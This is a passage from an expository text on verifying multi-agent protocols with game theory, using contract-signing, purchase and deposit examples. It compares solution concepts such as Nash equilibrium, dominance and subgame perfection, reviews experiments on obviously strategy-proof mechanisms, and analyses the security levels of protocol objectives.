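Researchers who check such properties by computer have turned this disagreement into two separate questions. Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues (2016), in *Rational Verification*, consider systems of programs that act for different owners. The analyst writes a property φ in temporal logic, a formal language for describing how a run unfolds. One such property would be that if Bob ever gets Alice's signature, Alice eventually gets his. The analyst can then ask:

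- E-Nash: does φ hold in some Nash equilibrium?
- A-Nash: does φ hold in every Nash equilibrium?

The argument for looking only at equilibria is that many possible runs will never happen. eBay auctions have deadlines, and bidders often wait until the last possible moment to bid, which is called sniping. An analyst who checks all possible runs will find some with early bids and some with late ones, and can see that late bids are the ones to expect only by considering what the bidders want.

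Wooldridge and colleagues go further and argue that such a system has no single standard of correctness, because each program is correct if it rationally pursues its own owner's goals. The designer of a signing protocol, however, does have a standard, which is that both parties get a contract. E-Nash and A-Nash make sense on either view, since φ can be whatever the person asking cares about.

If the answer to E-Nash is yes, the goal is reached in at least one equilibrium, and the designer can write instructions that prescribe that equilibrium. The designer still has to get everyone to expect it and not another. If the answer is no, any instructions that reach the goal give some participant a reason to deviate. The answer is no for the effectiveness of the naive protocol, so rewording it will not help Alice and Bob. They need a different game, for example one with a TTP or with a penalty for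 Bob.

A yes answer to A-Nash guarantees more than a yes answer to E-Nash, because φ holds whichever equilibrium the participants settle on, provided they settle on one. If the answer is no, φ fails in some equilibrium, which the designer can find by solving E-Nash for ¬φ. With the TTP, the answer for effectiveness is yes to E-Nash but no to A-Nash, because effectiveness fails in the equilibrium where both participants stop.

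A designer can sometimes close this gap with a small payment. It is an equilibrium for both parties to stop only because, when Bob stops, Alice gets 1 whether or not she sends her signature to the TTP. Suppose the TTP pays her a bonus of 0.1 for sending it. Signing now gives her 1.1 if Bob stops and 2.1 if he signs, while stopping gives her 1, so she signs either way. Bob then gets 2 by signing and 1 by stopping, so he signs too. The only remaining equilibrium is for both to sign, so the protocol is both self-enforcing and correct for effectiveness. The TTP would have to watch for people who open contracts they do not want in order to collect the bonus.

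The other way to close the gap is to use a solution concept stricter than Nash equilibrium, which rules out the outcome where both participants stop, without needing a bonus.

### When there is no equilibrium

If a game has no equilibrium, A-Nash holds vacuously, because no equilibrium fails to meet the goal. E-Nash does not have this weakness, because it requires at least one equilibrium that meets the goal.

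Suppose Bob sells Alice goods for 5 euros. They cost him 3 to make and are worth 10 to her. He can send garbage instead, which costs him nothing. Alice can pay without looking, or spend 1 on checking the goods first and refuse to pay for garbage. They choose at the same time, and the payoffs in euros, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bob sends the goods | Bob sends garbage |
|---|---|---|
| Alice checks | 4, 2 | −1, 0 |
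| Alice does not check | 5, 2 | −5, 5 |

If Alice checks, Bob does better to send the goods. If he sends the goods, she does better not to check. If she doesn't check, he does better to send garbage, and if he sends garbage, she does better to check. So there is no Nash equilibrium unless the players randomize. Suppose the objective is that Alice never pays for garbage. A-Nash is the problem of deciding whether every Nash equilibrium satisfies the objective. If the players can't randomize, the answer is yes because there is no equilibrium to violate it, although nothing prevents Bob from cheating her.

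If a system has no equilibrium, the answer to A-Nash is trivially yes. The answer to E-Nash is no, and self-enforcement fails because the prescribed profile cannot be an equilibrium. Wooldridge and colleagues treat the existence of an equilibrium as a separate question and call a system without one inherently unstable. A careful analyst would answer that question before relying on a yes to A-Nash.

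This is why Jamroga and colleagues added their fallback, which requires every profile to meet the objective when none is rational. In the example, the protocol fails because Bob can send garbage when Alice does not check. An analysis with mixed strategies supports this conclusion. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players can randomize. In this game's equilibrium, Alice checks with probability 3/5 and Bob sends garbage with probability 1/5, so Alice pays for garbage 8% of the time.

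The same problem can arise in games that never end. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games*, the thesis by Brice (2024–2025), has an example in which Alice and Bob take turns forever and each player's payoff is their average reward in the long run. While neither leaves, Alice gets 0 and Bob gets 3. Alice can leave on any of her turns, after which both get 1. Bob can leave on any of his turns, after which both get 2. A third participant, the Leader, has no choices and always gets 0. In general, the Leader stands for the system the designer controls, and the designer wants to know what the Leader's strategy guarantees when the others respond rationally.

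Here a rational response means a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a profile that remains a Nash equilibrium after every possible history of play. *Subgame-perfect Equilibria in Mean-payoff Games* (2021) gives this game between Alice and Bob as an example that has none. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. Suppose that from some point on Alice never plans to leave. Bob will then stay forever and get 3. But Alice gets 0, so she would do better to leave. She must therefore plan to leave on infinitely many of her turns.
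2. Take any turn on which Alice plans to leave. If the game reaches Bob's turn just before it, Bob will leave first, because this gives him 2 instead of 1.
3. So on any turn when she plans to leave, Alice would do better to wait. Before her next planned departure, Bob will leave and she will get 2 instead of 1. Her plan to leave was therefore not rational, which contradicts step 1.

The Leader always gets 0, but the Leader's strategy still passes the test of guaranteeing a payoff above 1, because there are no rational responses to it. Brice uses the term "temptation of chaos" for this problem, in which a strategy can count as good simply because it leaves the other participants with no rational way to respond.

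To fix this, Brice considers the responses that are as rational as possible. In an ε-equilibrium, nobody can gain more than ε by deviating, so an ordinary equilibrium has ε = 0. The analyst finds the smallest ε for which such a response exists and requires the Leader's guarantee to hold for all responses with that ε. In the example, the smallest ε is 1. If Alice and Bob both plan to leave at every opportunity, Alice could gain 1 by waiting for Bob, and Bob could gain nothing. The Leader still gets 0, so the strategy now fails, as it should.

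Brice and colleagues had already proposed a slightly weaker form of this remedy in their 2023 paper, where the analyst picks one ε for all the Leader's possible strategies. A strategy that leaves the others with no response at that ε still passes, because there is no response to test it against. The thesis closes this gap by giving each strategy its own smallest ε. In the other kinds of game that Brice studied, equilibria always exist, so the remedy changes nothing.

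The fallback to all profiles is the stricter of the two repairs, because a protocol that works in every profile also works in the most rational ones. The protocol for Alice's purchase fails under the fallback but passes under the other repair with ε = 1. If Alice checks and Bob sends the goods, the most anyone can gain by deviating is the 1 euro that Alice would save by not checking. In each of the other three profiles, somebody can gain at least 2 euros, so ε = 1 rules them out. Passing the protocol is reasonable if Alice checks out of habit and hardly notices the cost, but too lenient if she buys from Bob every week, because sooner or later she will skip a check.

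The smallest ε also depends on the units of the payoffs. If Alice's payoffs are written in cents and Bob's stay in euros, her preferences are the same, but her gain from skipping the check becomes 100. The smallest possible gain is now the 2 that Bob could get by being honest when Alice checks, so the most rational profile is the one in which she checks and he sends garbage. Alice still never pays for garbage, but she no longer gets the goods. If the objective were that she gets them, the protocol would pass in euros and fail in cents. Rescaling the payoffs leaves ordinary equilibria unchanged, as Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note.

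Brice's remedy therefore suits cases where all payoffs are in the same unit, such as money. The fallback works with any solution concept and needs only a ranking of the outcomes, but it is open to the same objection as worst-case correctness. Once no equilibrium remains, a single bad run makes the protocol incorrect, even if Bob would have to ruin himself to produce that run.

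## Choosing the notion of rationality

Jamroga and colleagues leave the solution concept open, so anyone checking a protocol has to pick one. Most of the verdicts so far are based on Nash equilibrium. Under other concepts, the two signing protocols get different verdicts, even with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0.

### The signing protocols again

A strategy is undominated if no other strategy is at least as good in every case and better in some case. To find a player's undominated strategies, an analyst compares the player's strategies against everything the other player might do, without judging what the other player is likely to do.

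In the naive protocol, Bob gets 1 either way if Alice stops. If she signs, he gets 3 by stopping and 2 by signing, so stopping dominates signing for him. Alice always gets 1 by stopping. Signing gives her 2 if Bob replies and 0 if he doesn't, so neither of her strategies dominates the other. Under undominated strategies, there are therefore two rational profiles: both stop, or Alice signs and Bob keeps her signature without replying. The second is unfair, so the naive protocol is correct for fairness under Nash equilibrium but not under undominated strategies.

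The result for the protocol with the trusted third party (TTP) changes in the other direction. Signing gives Alice 1 if Bob stops and 2 if he signs, while stopping gives her 1 either way, so signing dominates stopping for her. The same is true for Bob. The only rational profile is for both to sign, so the protocol is now correct for effectiveness, which it wasn't under Nash equilibrium.

The verdicts differ because the two concepts treat Alice's expectations differently. In a Nash equilibrium of the naive protocol, she correctly expects Bob to cheat and so doesn't sign. Under undominated strategies, she may still sign in the hope that he is honest. With the TTP, a Nash equilibrium allows her to stop if she is certain that Bob will stop. Dominance rules this out, because signing might help her and cannot hurt her.

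If Alice knows Bob's payoffs in the naive protocol, she can work out that he won't reply, which makes stopping better for her (1 instead of 0). This second round of elimination leaves only the profile where both stop, so the protocol is fair again, but its fairness depends on Alice knowing Bob's payoffs.

Jamroga and colleagues also apply Halpern and Rong's maximum perfect cooperative equilibrium, which suits players who take risks to get a better outcome. In the naive protocol, the only such equilibrium is for both to sign, so the protocol is fair and effective under this concept. But signing would be bad advice for Alice, because Bob still gains by cheating her and nothing in the game punishes him.

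### An empty threat

The order of play matters when a protocol relies on punishment. Suppose a seller and a buyer both pay into a joint deposit before they trade. If the seller ships the goods, each side gains 2. If the seller withholds them, the buyer can burn the deposit, which costs each side 5, or concede, which leaves the seller with 3 and the buyer with −3. The protocol tells the seller to ship, and tells the buyer to burn the deposit if the goods don't arrive. The payoffs, with the seller's first, are:

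| | Buyer would burn | Buyer would concede |
|---|---|---|
| Seller ships | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Seller withholds | −5, −5 | 3, −3 |

Following the protocol is a Nash equilibrium. The seller would get −5 instead of 2 by withholding. The buyer would gain nothing by planning to concede, because the seller ships and the buyer never has to carry out either plan.

But if the seller withholds the goods anyway, the buyer has to choose between losing 5 and losing 3, and does better to concede. A seller who foresees this will withhold the goods and get 3 instead of 2. The only subgame-perfect equilibrium is therefore for the seller to withhold and the buyer to concede. Brice calls threats like the buyer's non-credible, and subgame perfection excludes them by requiring the players' plans to be an equilibrium after every history.

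The protocol is thus self-enforcing under Nash equilibrium but not under subgame-perfect equilibrium. It also fails under undominated strategies, because conceding dominates burning for the buyer and withholding remains undominated for the seller.

One repair is to make the threat worth carrying out. If burning cost the buyer only 2, the buyer would rather burn than concede, and the seller would ship. Another is to have a program burn the deposit automatically, but the program would have to detect whether the goods arrived.

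An empty threat can still work on a seller who isn't sure the buyer will act rationally. If the seller thinks the buyer will burn the deposit with probability p, the seller earns 3 − 8p on average by withholding the goods, which is less than 2 when p is above one eighth. A buyer with a reputation for spite may therefore get the goods. A buyer who trades every week might burn one deposit to make later threats believable, but a model of this would have to include the later trades.

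Subgame perfection can also improve a verdict. In the protocol with the TTP, Bob acts only after the TTP has received Alice's signature and asked for his. At that point he gets 2 by signing and 1 by stopping, so he signs. Alice can foresee this, so she signs too. The equilibrium where both stop disappears, because it relies on Bob planning to refuse a request he would want to accept.

### What each concept assumes about the players

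An analyst who uses undominated strategies assumes that players know the rules and their own payoffs, and that they never turn down a chance to gain something at no risk. The players need no beliefs about each other. The prediction is precise if every player has a dominant strategy, one that is at least as good as any other in every case. If the analyst counts only profiles of dominant strategies as rational, the naive protocol has no rational profile, because Alice has no dominant strategy. The fallback for such games requires every profile to be fair, and some are not, so the protocol fails.

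Nash equilibrium requires players to predict each other's strategies correctly. Jamroga and colleagues consider this natural for a game that people play repeatedly until their behavior settles. In a game played only once, the equilibrium might describe the end point of the players' reasoning. Two strangers who sign one contract have no earlier rounds to learn from, so they would have to reach the equilibrium by reasoning alone.

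Subgame perfection also requires players to reason ahead and expect everyone to act in their own interest at every later step, even after somebody has broken the rules. In the deposit game, the seller must know that burning costs the buyer more than conceding, and must trust the buyer to weigh this calmly after being cheated.

The last concept in this table keeps only equilibria that are not worse for everybody than some other equilibrium.

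| Concept | What players must do | Rational profiles, naive protocol | Rational profiles, protocol with TTP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undominated strategies | know the rules and their own payoffs | both stop; Alice signs and Bob stops | both sign |
| Nash equilibrium | expect each other's strategies correctly | both stop | both stop; both sign |
| Subgame-perfect equilibrium | also reason ahead about every later step | both stop | both sign |
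| Best equilibrium for all | also coordinate | both stop | both sign |

Other concepts allow for players who randomize, for groups who change their strategies together, or for participants with limited computing power.

### Assuming the best equilibrium

Jamroga and colleagues argue for the last row on the grounds that no player should consider an equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another one. With the TTP, Alice and Bob both prefer the equilibrium in which they sign, so they should expect each other to sign.

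The objection to rational exchange applies here too. Alice may agree and still doubt that Bob will take part, because they choose separately. Jamroga and colleagues say that concepts that always lead friendly players to a good outcome depend on optimistic assumptions about the players' goodwill and ability to coordinate.

Players may also disagree about which equilibrium is best. In an example from Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, a wife and husband would rather go out together than separately, but she prefers the opera and he prefers football. Going together to either event is an equilibrium. Neither equilibrium is worse for both spouses, so the rule doesn't choose between them.

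A protocol could choose for the couple. For example, each could say how they would respond to the other's choice, and the protocol could pick the wife's favorite among the resulting equilibria. The husband then has a reason to lie and say he would go to the match even if she went to the opera. If he does, going to the match together is the only equilibrium left, so the protocol has to choose it.

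In the experiment in *Lies, Labels, and Mechanisms* (2026), the best equilibrium for the subjects playing workers required them to lie. When they had to lie explicitly, they reached this equilibrium much less often, and their behavior shifted toward the truthful equilibrium. In one version, the additional truthfulness cost the workers $1.01 in total and earned the subject playing the "staffer" $0.90. An analyst who assumed that the workers would coordinate on their best equilibrium would have predicted the wrong behavior.

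### Whether people recognize a dominant strategy

Dominance requires less of the players, but they still have to notice which strategy is dominant. Economists have tested whether people do so in strategy-proof mechanisms, which are procedures, such as some auctions, where acting on your true preferences is a dominant strategy.

In a second-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is a dominant strategy, because a higher bid can only make you win at a price above that value, and a lower bid can only make you miss a price below it. In an ascending clock auction, the price rises until only one bidder is left, and quitting when the price reaches your value is a dominant strategy. The two auctions have the same result if everyone plays their dominant strategy.

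Shengwu Li's *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (2017) proposes a stricter condition than dominance to explain why the clock auction is easier. A strategy is obviously dominant if, at any point where a player might first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. Suppose the item is worth $10 to you. While the clock is below $10, quitting gives you nothing, and the worst result of staying until $10 is also nothing. In the second-price sealed-bid auction, bidding $10 might win you nothing, while bidding $11 might win you the item for $5. To see that $10 is the better bid, you have to compare the two for each bid that the others might make.

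Obvious dominance also reduces the need to trust the organizer. In the sealed-bid auction, a dishonest auctioneer can invent a second-highest bid just below yours, and bidding your true value is then no longer the best strategy. In the clock auction, staying until the price reaches your value is best even if the other bidders are fake. More generally, Li proved that if the organizer can make a participant only those promises whose violation that participant could detect, then the organizer can carry out exactly the rules that have an obviously strategy-proof version.

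Li tested the theory on 144 students in 36 groups of four. Each group played either sealed-bid or clock auctions, with ten rounds of a standard version and ten of an unfamiliar one. In the first five standard rounds, the price differed from the dominant-strategy price by an average of $8.04 with sealed bids and $3.19 with the clock. In the last five, the average differences fell to $4.99 and $1.77. The winner's expected profit under dominant strategies was only about $4.

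The groups also divided four cash prizes, with a random order of priority. In one version, players submitted ranked lists and a computer gave each the highest-ranked prize still available. In the other, players took turns picking a prize. Both versions are strategy-proof, but only the second is obviously strategy-proof. The outcome differed from the dominant-strategy outcome in 36% of games with lists and 7% of games where players took turns. Li then ran a single round with 404 new subjects and stakes twelve times as high, and the rates were 40% and 8%.

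### What the later experiments found

The difference between the auctions is robust, but its cause is less clear. *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement* (Zhang, 2026) reviews a replication by Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch that added a version in which subjects submit a sealed bid and then watch a clock determine the result. This version is not obviously strategy-proof, yet it removed about half of the difference in truthful bidding between the two formats. Letting subjects bid during the clock, the feature that makes the auction obviously strategy-proof, removed only another 12%, which was not statistically significant. Seeing rivals quit accounted for almost 40% of the difference, though it should not matter to bidders who know what the item is worth to them.

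Zhang suggests that the clock helps because it leads bidders to compare each price with the next. Bidders might also learn from watching their own bids play out, and the replication cannot separate the two explanations.

Obvious dominance is also an imperfect measure of how hard a game is. Suppose two players each pick a number from 0 to 10, and each receives their own number plus 20 times the other's. It is easy to see that 10 is the best choice, but it isn't obviously dominant, because picking 10 might yield only 10 and picking 0 might yield 200. In a Sudoku puzzle, the correct solution is obviously dominant, since every other solution earns nothing, but it can still be hard to find.

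A preregistered experiment with 200 subjects in *Top Trading Cycles vs. the Crawler* (Chernulich, Hanaki and Tamura, 2026) also suggests that the form of the decisions matters. Groups of five exchanged objects ordered along a line, like work shifts. Each person had a favorite and liked objects less the further they were from it. In the obviously strategy-proof procedure, subjects moved along the line one object at a time and decided at each step whether to stop or continue. They achieved 93% of the benefit that truthful play would have brought, compared with 80% to 86% in three other strategy-proof procedures. Their first choices were truthful 94% of the time, compared with 52% to 69% in the others.

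Another procedure also asked for choices step by step, but it was not obviously strategy-proof, and it had the lowest efficiency of the four. In the best procedure, 63% of people played truthfully throughout, compared with 66% in one of the procedures that used ranked lists. The best procedure was more efficient than that one, but the difference is no longer statistically significant when the analysis treats each session as one cluster, because the experiment had only two sessions per procedure.

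### Mistakes with real stakes

People also miss dominant strategies when much more than a few dollars is at stake. Applicants to graduate programs in psychology in Israel rank the places they want, and an algorithm assigns them. Being rejected by a preferred place never hurts an applicant's chance of getting a less preferred one, so ranking truthfully is a dominant strategy, and the organizers repeatedly told applicants this. Some programs offered the same place with or without funding that carried no obligations. In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer examined the 704 lists from 2014 and 2015 that included an unfunded place in a program that also offered funded ones. In 137 of them (19.5%), the applicant had ranked the funded place below the unfunded one or left it out. Applicants whom no program wanted were twice as likely to do this.

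Other mistakes are harder to see because researchers rarely know what applicants really want. In *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018) avoided this problem by using payments to set the preferences of 1,714 medical students in an online experiment. The students had recently used the same algorithm to apply for hospital jobs. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), 23% of them submitted untruthful lists.

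Some of these mistakes may cost little. *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) found that 11% of college applicants in Hungary passed up a free chance of a tuition waiver. Between 12.3% and 18.7% of these choices cost the applicant money, $6,600 on average. An earlier version, *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, found that the rate of mistakes quadrupled in programs where a reform had made waivers harder to get. Applicants who think they have no chance of a waiver lose little by not asking for one.

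The same reasoning applies to Alice and the TTP. Signing is obviously dominant for Alice, since the worst result of signing and the best result of stopping are both 1. This makes the protocol easy to understand, but if she thinks there is a 5% chance that Bob will sign, signing gains her only 0.05 on average, and she may not bother. Her software can reduce this risk by making signing the default.

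### Starting from the weakest assumption

A practical rule is to judge a protocol under the weakest assumption about its participants that still guarantees the objective. The protocol with the TTP is fair whatever Alice and Bob do, so its fairness needs no equilibrium argument. It is effective only if they take a chance of getting a contract when they risk nothing by doing so. The naive protocol is fair only if Alice predicts that Bob will cheat, so nobody should promise fairness to strangers who use it.

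Small changes in a protocol can change the rationality assumption it needs. Suppose the TTP charges 0.5 to anyone who submits a signature. Signing now gives Alice 0.5 if Bob stops and 1.5 if he signs, so it no longer dominates stopping, which gives her 1. To choose signing, she has to work out that Bob will want to sign once the TTP asks him. The protocol is still effective under subgame-perfect equilibrium, but no longer under undominated strategies. If the TTP charges the fee only for completed contracts, signing gives her 1 or 1.5 and is dominant again.

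The solution concepts cannot all be ranked from weak to strong. Every subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so fairness under Nash equilibrium carries over to subgame-perfect equilibrium whenever a subgame-perfect equilibrium exists. Undominated strategies and Nash equilibrium are not related in this way, as the signing protocols show, since neither is a special case of the other. If it isn't clear which of these two describes the participants better, the analyst should check the protocol under both.

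Designing for the weakest assumption about rationality can be too restrictive or impossible. Li proved that top trading cycles, a standard procedure for exchanging objects, has no obviously strategy-proof version for three or more people with unrestricted preferences. Li also considers obvious strategy-proofness too demanding when the participants are expert strategists and a trusted third party audits the mechanism thoroughly.

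A designer may prefer a mechanism whose participants can't work out their best strategy. Jiangtao Li and Piotr Dworczak (2024) showed that the designer then can't predict what participants will do, but can still be better off however they resolve their confusion. The definition of correctness by Jamroga and colleagues can also cover this case, provided the solution concept returns every profile that confused participants might choose.

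## Judging a protocol when the payoffs are unknown

All the judgments so far were based on known payoffs. But someone who publishes a protocol for strangers does not know whether the person playing Bob will care about his reputation.

### Correct for every possible payoff

One response is to require the protocol to be correct whatever the payoffs are. Jamroga and colleagues call such a protocol valid and proved that validity is possible only for trivial objectives, which every run meets.

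The proof gives every participant a payoff of 0 in every run. Under Nash equilibrium, every profile is then rational, because nobody can ever gain anything. For other solution concepts, the proof assumes only that relabeling the players' strategies doesn't change which ones count as rational:

1. If the concept returns no profile, the fallback requires every profile to meet the objective.
2. If it returns a profile s, take any other profile s′ and relabel each player's strategies so that s becomes s′. All payoffs are 0, so the relabeled game is the same game, and the concept must return s′ as well.
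3. The concept therefore returns every profile, and all of them must meet the objective.

Melissen has another argument for Nash equilibrium. If everybody gets 1 in a particular run that breaks the objective and 0 in all other runs, nobody gains by leaving that run, so it is rational. This argument works even if participants follow the protocol whenever they have nothing to gain by deviating, as Aiyer and colleagues assume. Under that assumption, constant payoffs would make everybody honest.

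The framework of Jamroga and colleagues includes a solution concept that depends on how strategies are labeled, although they say they know of none. It is the rule that designated parties follow the protocol, which singles out the strategies that the protocol prescribes. Worst-case correctness doesn't need payoffs because it assumes that some participants follow this rule. An analyst who drops that assumption needs to assume something about those participants' preferences instead. Asharov and Lindell found a similar limit for secret sharing, where the number of rounds must depend on the payoffs.

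### Participants who want the goal

Jamroga and colleagues assume that some participants support the objective. A participant supports an objective γ if they prefer every run that meets γ to every run that does not. A set D of participants defends γ if the protocol is correct for γ under every choice of payoffs in which all members of D support γ. The members of D are then called defenders. The analyst assumes nothing about how defenders rank the runs that meet γ, or about anyone else's payoffs.

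Support is a demanding condition. With the original payoffs, Alice would most like to get Bob's signature without giving him hers, so she does not support fairness in a protocol that lets her do this. She does support it in the naive protocol, where the only possible unfair result is that Bob gets her signature and she gets nothing. Melissen suggests expecting each party to defend fairness only towards themselves.

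Defenders need not be honest. An Alice who defends fairness does whatever serves her own preferences, and she might refuse to sign.

If a set of defenders suffices, so does any larger set, because each added defender rules out some payoffs that the protocol would otherwise have to handle. Jamroga and colleagues therefore list only the minimal sets that suffice, and call this list the protocol's security level. A level of {{Bob}, {TTP}} means that the objective is safe if either Bob or the trusted third party (TTP) supports it. The list is empty if even all the participants together do not suffice.

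### The naive protocol again

The naive protocol has three possible results: nobody gets a signature, only Bob gets one, or both do. Each participant has a payoff for each result. The unfair result happens only when Alice signs and Bob stops.

Suppose first that Alice supports fairness and Bob's payoffs could be anything. Under Nash equilibrium, the unfair profile is never rational, because Alice would do better to stop. Both stopping is always an equilibrium, because Alice would get the unfair result if she signed instead, and nothing would change if Bob planned to sign. It is therefore enough that Alice supports fairness.

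Now suppose that only Bob supports fairness. The unfair profile is again not an equilibrium, because Bob would do better to reply. If Alice likes the exchange at least as much as no exchange, it is an equilibrium for both to sign. If she doesn't, it is an equilibrium for her to stop while Bob is ready to sign. So Bob's support alone is also enough, and the security level for fairness under Nash equilibrium is {{Alice}, {Bob}}.

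Under undominated strategies, Alice alone is not enough. If she wants the contract, signing is undominated for her, and Bob keeps her signature if he has his original payoffs. Bob alone is still enough, because replying is better for him if Alice signs and makes no difference if she stops. The security level is therefore {{Bob}}.

| Who supports fairness | Nash equilibrium | Undominated strategies |
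|---|---|---|
| Nobody | not safe | not safe |
| Alice | safe | not safe |
| Bob | safe | safe |
| Both | safe | safe |

Alice's defense under Nash equilibrium is to not sign, which helps her only if she correctly predicts that Bob will cheat. Bob's defense is to reply, as the protocol requires, so it protects Alice even if she knows nothing about him.

The Nash result also depends on attaching payoffs to outcomes, as Melissen does, rather than to strategy profiles. Suppose Bob could prefer being ready to sign over not being ready, even when Alice stops and nothing happens. Then the players' choices might cycle. Bob gets ready to sign, Alice signs, Bob keeps her signature, Alice stops, and Bob gets ready again. Each change benefits the player who makes it, so there is no equilibrium. The fallback then applies, and the protocol fails.

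### When everybody wants the goal

A goal that every participant supports is safe under some solution concepts, but not necessarily under all. Jamroga and colleagues proved that it is safe under any concept that always returns at least one profile and never returns one that is worse for everybody than another. If such a concept returned a profile that missed the goal, everybody would prefer any profile that met it, which contradicts the second condition.

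They count subgame-perfect equilibrium among these concepts. This is a mistake, because with the original payoffs the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the naive protocol gives each party 1, while the exchange would give each 2. Universal support is still enough for subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which players see all earlier moves, but for a different reason. Whenever the goal is still within reach, the player to move can choose a branch that leads to it, and expects the later players, who want it too, to do the same. This argument does not apply to Bob in the naive protocol, because the exchange is not the outcome he most prefers.

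Nash equilibrium gives no such guarantee. With the TTP, it is an equilibrium for both parties to stop even if both want the contract more than anything else, because neither can get it by changing only their own strategy. Jamroga and colleagues therefore looked for a criterion that identifies the objectives that all participants together can defend under Nash equilibrium. It consists of two tests:

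- The reach test: from every profile outside the objective, some player can get inside by changing only their own strategy. In the paper's terms, the objective's "deviation closure" covers the whole game.
- The cycle test: the objective has a part that contains no cycle. To find the parts, draw a link between any two profiles in the objective that differ in one player's strategy. Profiles connected by a chain of links belong to the same part.

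An objective that passes both tests is safe. No profile outside it is an equilibrium, because some player can gain by moving inside. There is an equilibrium inside, and the players reach one if they start anywhere in the part without cycles and make profitable changes one at a time. They never leave the objective, because whoever left it would lose. They never return to an earlier profile, because the part has no cycles and no player gains by undoing their own profitable change. Since there are finitely many profiles, the changes must stop, and they stop at an equilibrium.

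Fairness passes the test in the naive protocol. The only unfair profile is Alice signing while Bob stops, and either of them can correct it by changing their own choice. The three fair profiles form a chain, from both stopping, to only Bob being ready to sign, to both signing, so they contain no cycle.

Effectiveness fails the reach test in both signing protocols, because two players have to change their strategies to get from both stopping to both signing. An objective that fails the reach test is never safe. If every player gets 100 inside the objective, 1 in a profile from which no player can reach it alone, and 0 everywhere else, then every player supports the objective, yet the profile worth 1 is an equilibrium. For the same reason, an objective that accepts only one profile is never safe if at least two players have a choice.

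### Cycles that nobody goes round

Jamroga and colleagues also state the converse of the cycle test, that an objective is not safe if every part of it contains a cycle. They argue for this by choosing payoffs that lead the players round the cycle forever, with a high payoff for whoever has just moved. That choice doesn't work for every cycle.

Suppose Alice has three strategies, s₁, s₂ and s₃, Bob has two, t₁ and t₂, and the objective is that Bob plays t₁. The objective contains the profiles (s₁, t₁), (s₂, t₁) and (s₃, t₁). Alice can move from any of these to any other, so all three lie on a cycle, and the objective is not safe by the published criterion.

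But Alice is the only one who moves in this triangle. To gain at every step around it, she would have to prefer s₂ to s₁, s₃ to s₂, and s₁ to s₃, which is impossible whatever her payoffs are. She will settle on the strategy she likes best. Bob supports the objective, so t₁ is better for him than t₂ whatever Alice does. Bob's support alone is therefore enough to make the objective safe. Melissen states the theorem only for games where both players have at least three strategies, but the same thing happens if Bob gets a third strategy, t₃.

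Cycles that involve two players can be real. Suppose Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails, Bob can also quit, and the objective is that he doesn't. The payoffs, with Alice's first, are:

| | Bob: heads | Bob: tails | Bob: quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice: heads | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| Alice: tails | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both support the objective, but Alice wants to match and Bob wants to differ, so there is no equilibrium unless they randomize. The fallback therefore applies, and the objective fails because Bob could quit. This verdict is harsh, because quitting is Bob's worst choice whatever Alice does. An objective that passes the reach test can fail only when there is no equilibrium.

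In 2014, Jamroga and colleagues revised the criterion because different strategy profiles often lead to the same run. If Alice stops, for example, Bob's plan makes no difference. The new version applies both tests to results instead of profiles, and links two results if one player can get from one to the other by changing strategy.

Merging profiles this way loses information. With the TTP, "no contract" covers three profiles. From two of them, a single change produces the contract, so the new version links the two results, and effectiveness passes both tests. But the third profile, where both stop, is still an equilibrium. The naive protocol wrongly passes for effectiveness in the same way.

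The cycle test has the same problem. In the game of heads and tails, the acceptable results are "match" and "differ". Only one link joins them, so there is no cycle and the objective passes, even though the game has no equilibrium. Alice and Bob keep switching between the two results, with one player changing "match" to "differ" and the other changing it back.

Applying both tests to strategy profiles is therefore safer, even when several profiles lead to the same run. Passing both then proves that the objective is safe, and failing the reach test proves that it isn't. If an objective fails only the cycle test, the analyst has to check whether some choice of payoffs would make the players follow the cycle.

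### When participants randomize

Jamroga and colleagues also have a theorem for players who randomize: under Nash equilibrium, not even all participants together can defend a nontrivial objective.

The objective that Bob plays t₁ is a counterexample here too. Since t₁ is always better for Bob, he never plays t₂ with positive probability. The error in the proof is the step from the reach test to the claim that every strategy of every player appears somewhere in the objective. The test requires only that one player can get back into the objective, and Bob can do so from t₂.

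The rest of the proof supports a slightly weaker result. If each profile can have its own payoffs, the participants can defend only those nontrivial objectives that restrict a single participant. An objective that restricts two of them separately fails the reach test when both break their restrictions. An objective that depends on the combination of their choices fails because participants who randomize independently will sometimes produce the wrong combination.

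Randomizing also changes whose support is enough to guarantee fairness in the naive protocol. Suppose Alice supports fairness, valuing the exchange at 2, no exchange at 1 and being cheated at 0, and Bob doesn't care what happens. If he replies three times out of four, Alice gets 1.5 on average by signing, so she signs. This is an equilibrium in which she is cheated a quarter of the time. Alice's support is therefore no longer enough, but Bob's still is, because if he supports fairness, he does better by replying whenever there is any chance that Alice signs. The security level becomes {{Bob}}, the same as under undominated strategies.

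Jamroga and colleagues get a more hopeful result for optimal Nash equilibrium, which discards any equilibrium that is worse for everybody than another. If participants don't randomize, the reach test becomes unnecessary, because any equilibrium outside the objective is worse for all the defenders than one inside it. If they do randomize, Jamroga and colleagues prove that all participants together can defend an objective exactly when it splits into separate constraints on each of them. For example, "Alice signs and Bob signs" splits this way, but "Alice and Bob choose the same number" does not.

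For two participants, splitting is enough. Suppose Alice sometimes breaks her constraint in an equilibrium. Then Bob must sometimes break his too, or she would do better to keep to hers. Both end up with less than they would get from any run that meets the objective. Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in which both keep to their constraints, and both do better in it, so the bad equilibrium is not optimal. With three or more participants, this argument fails because somebody who keeps to their own constraint might profit from the others' misconduct.

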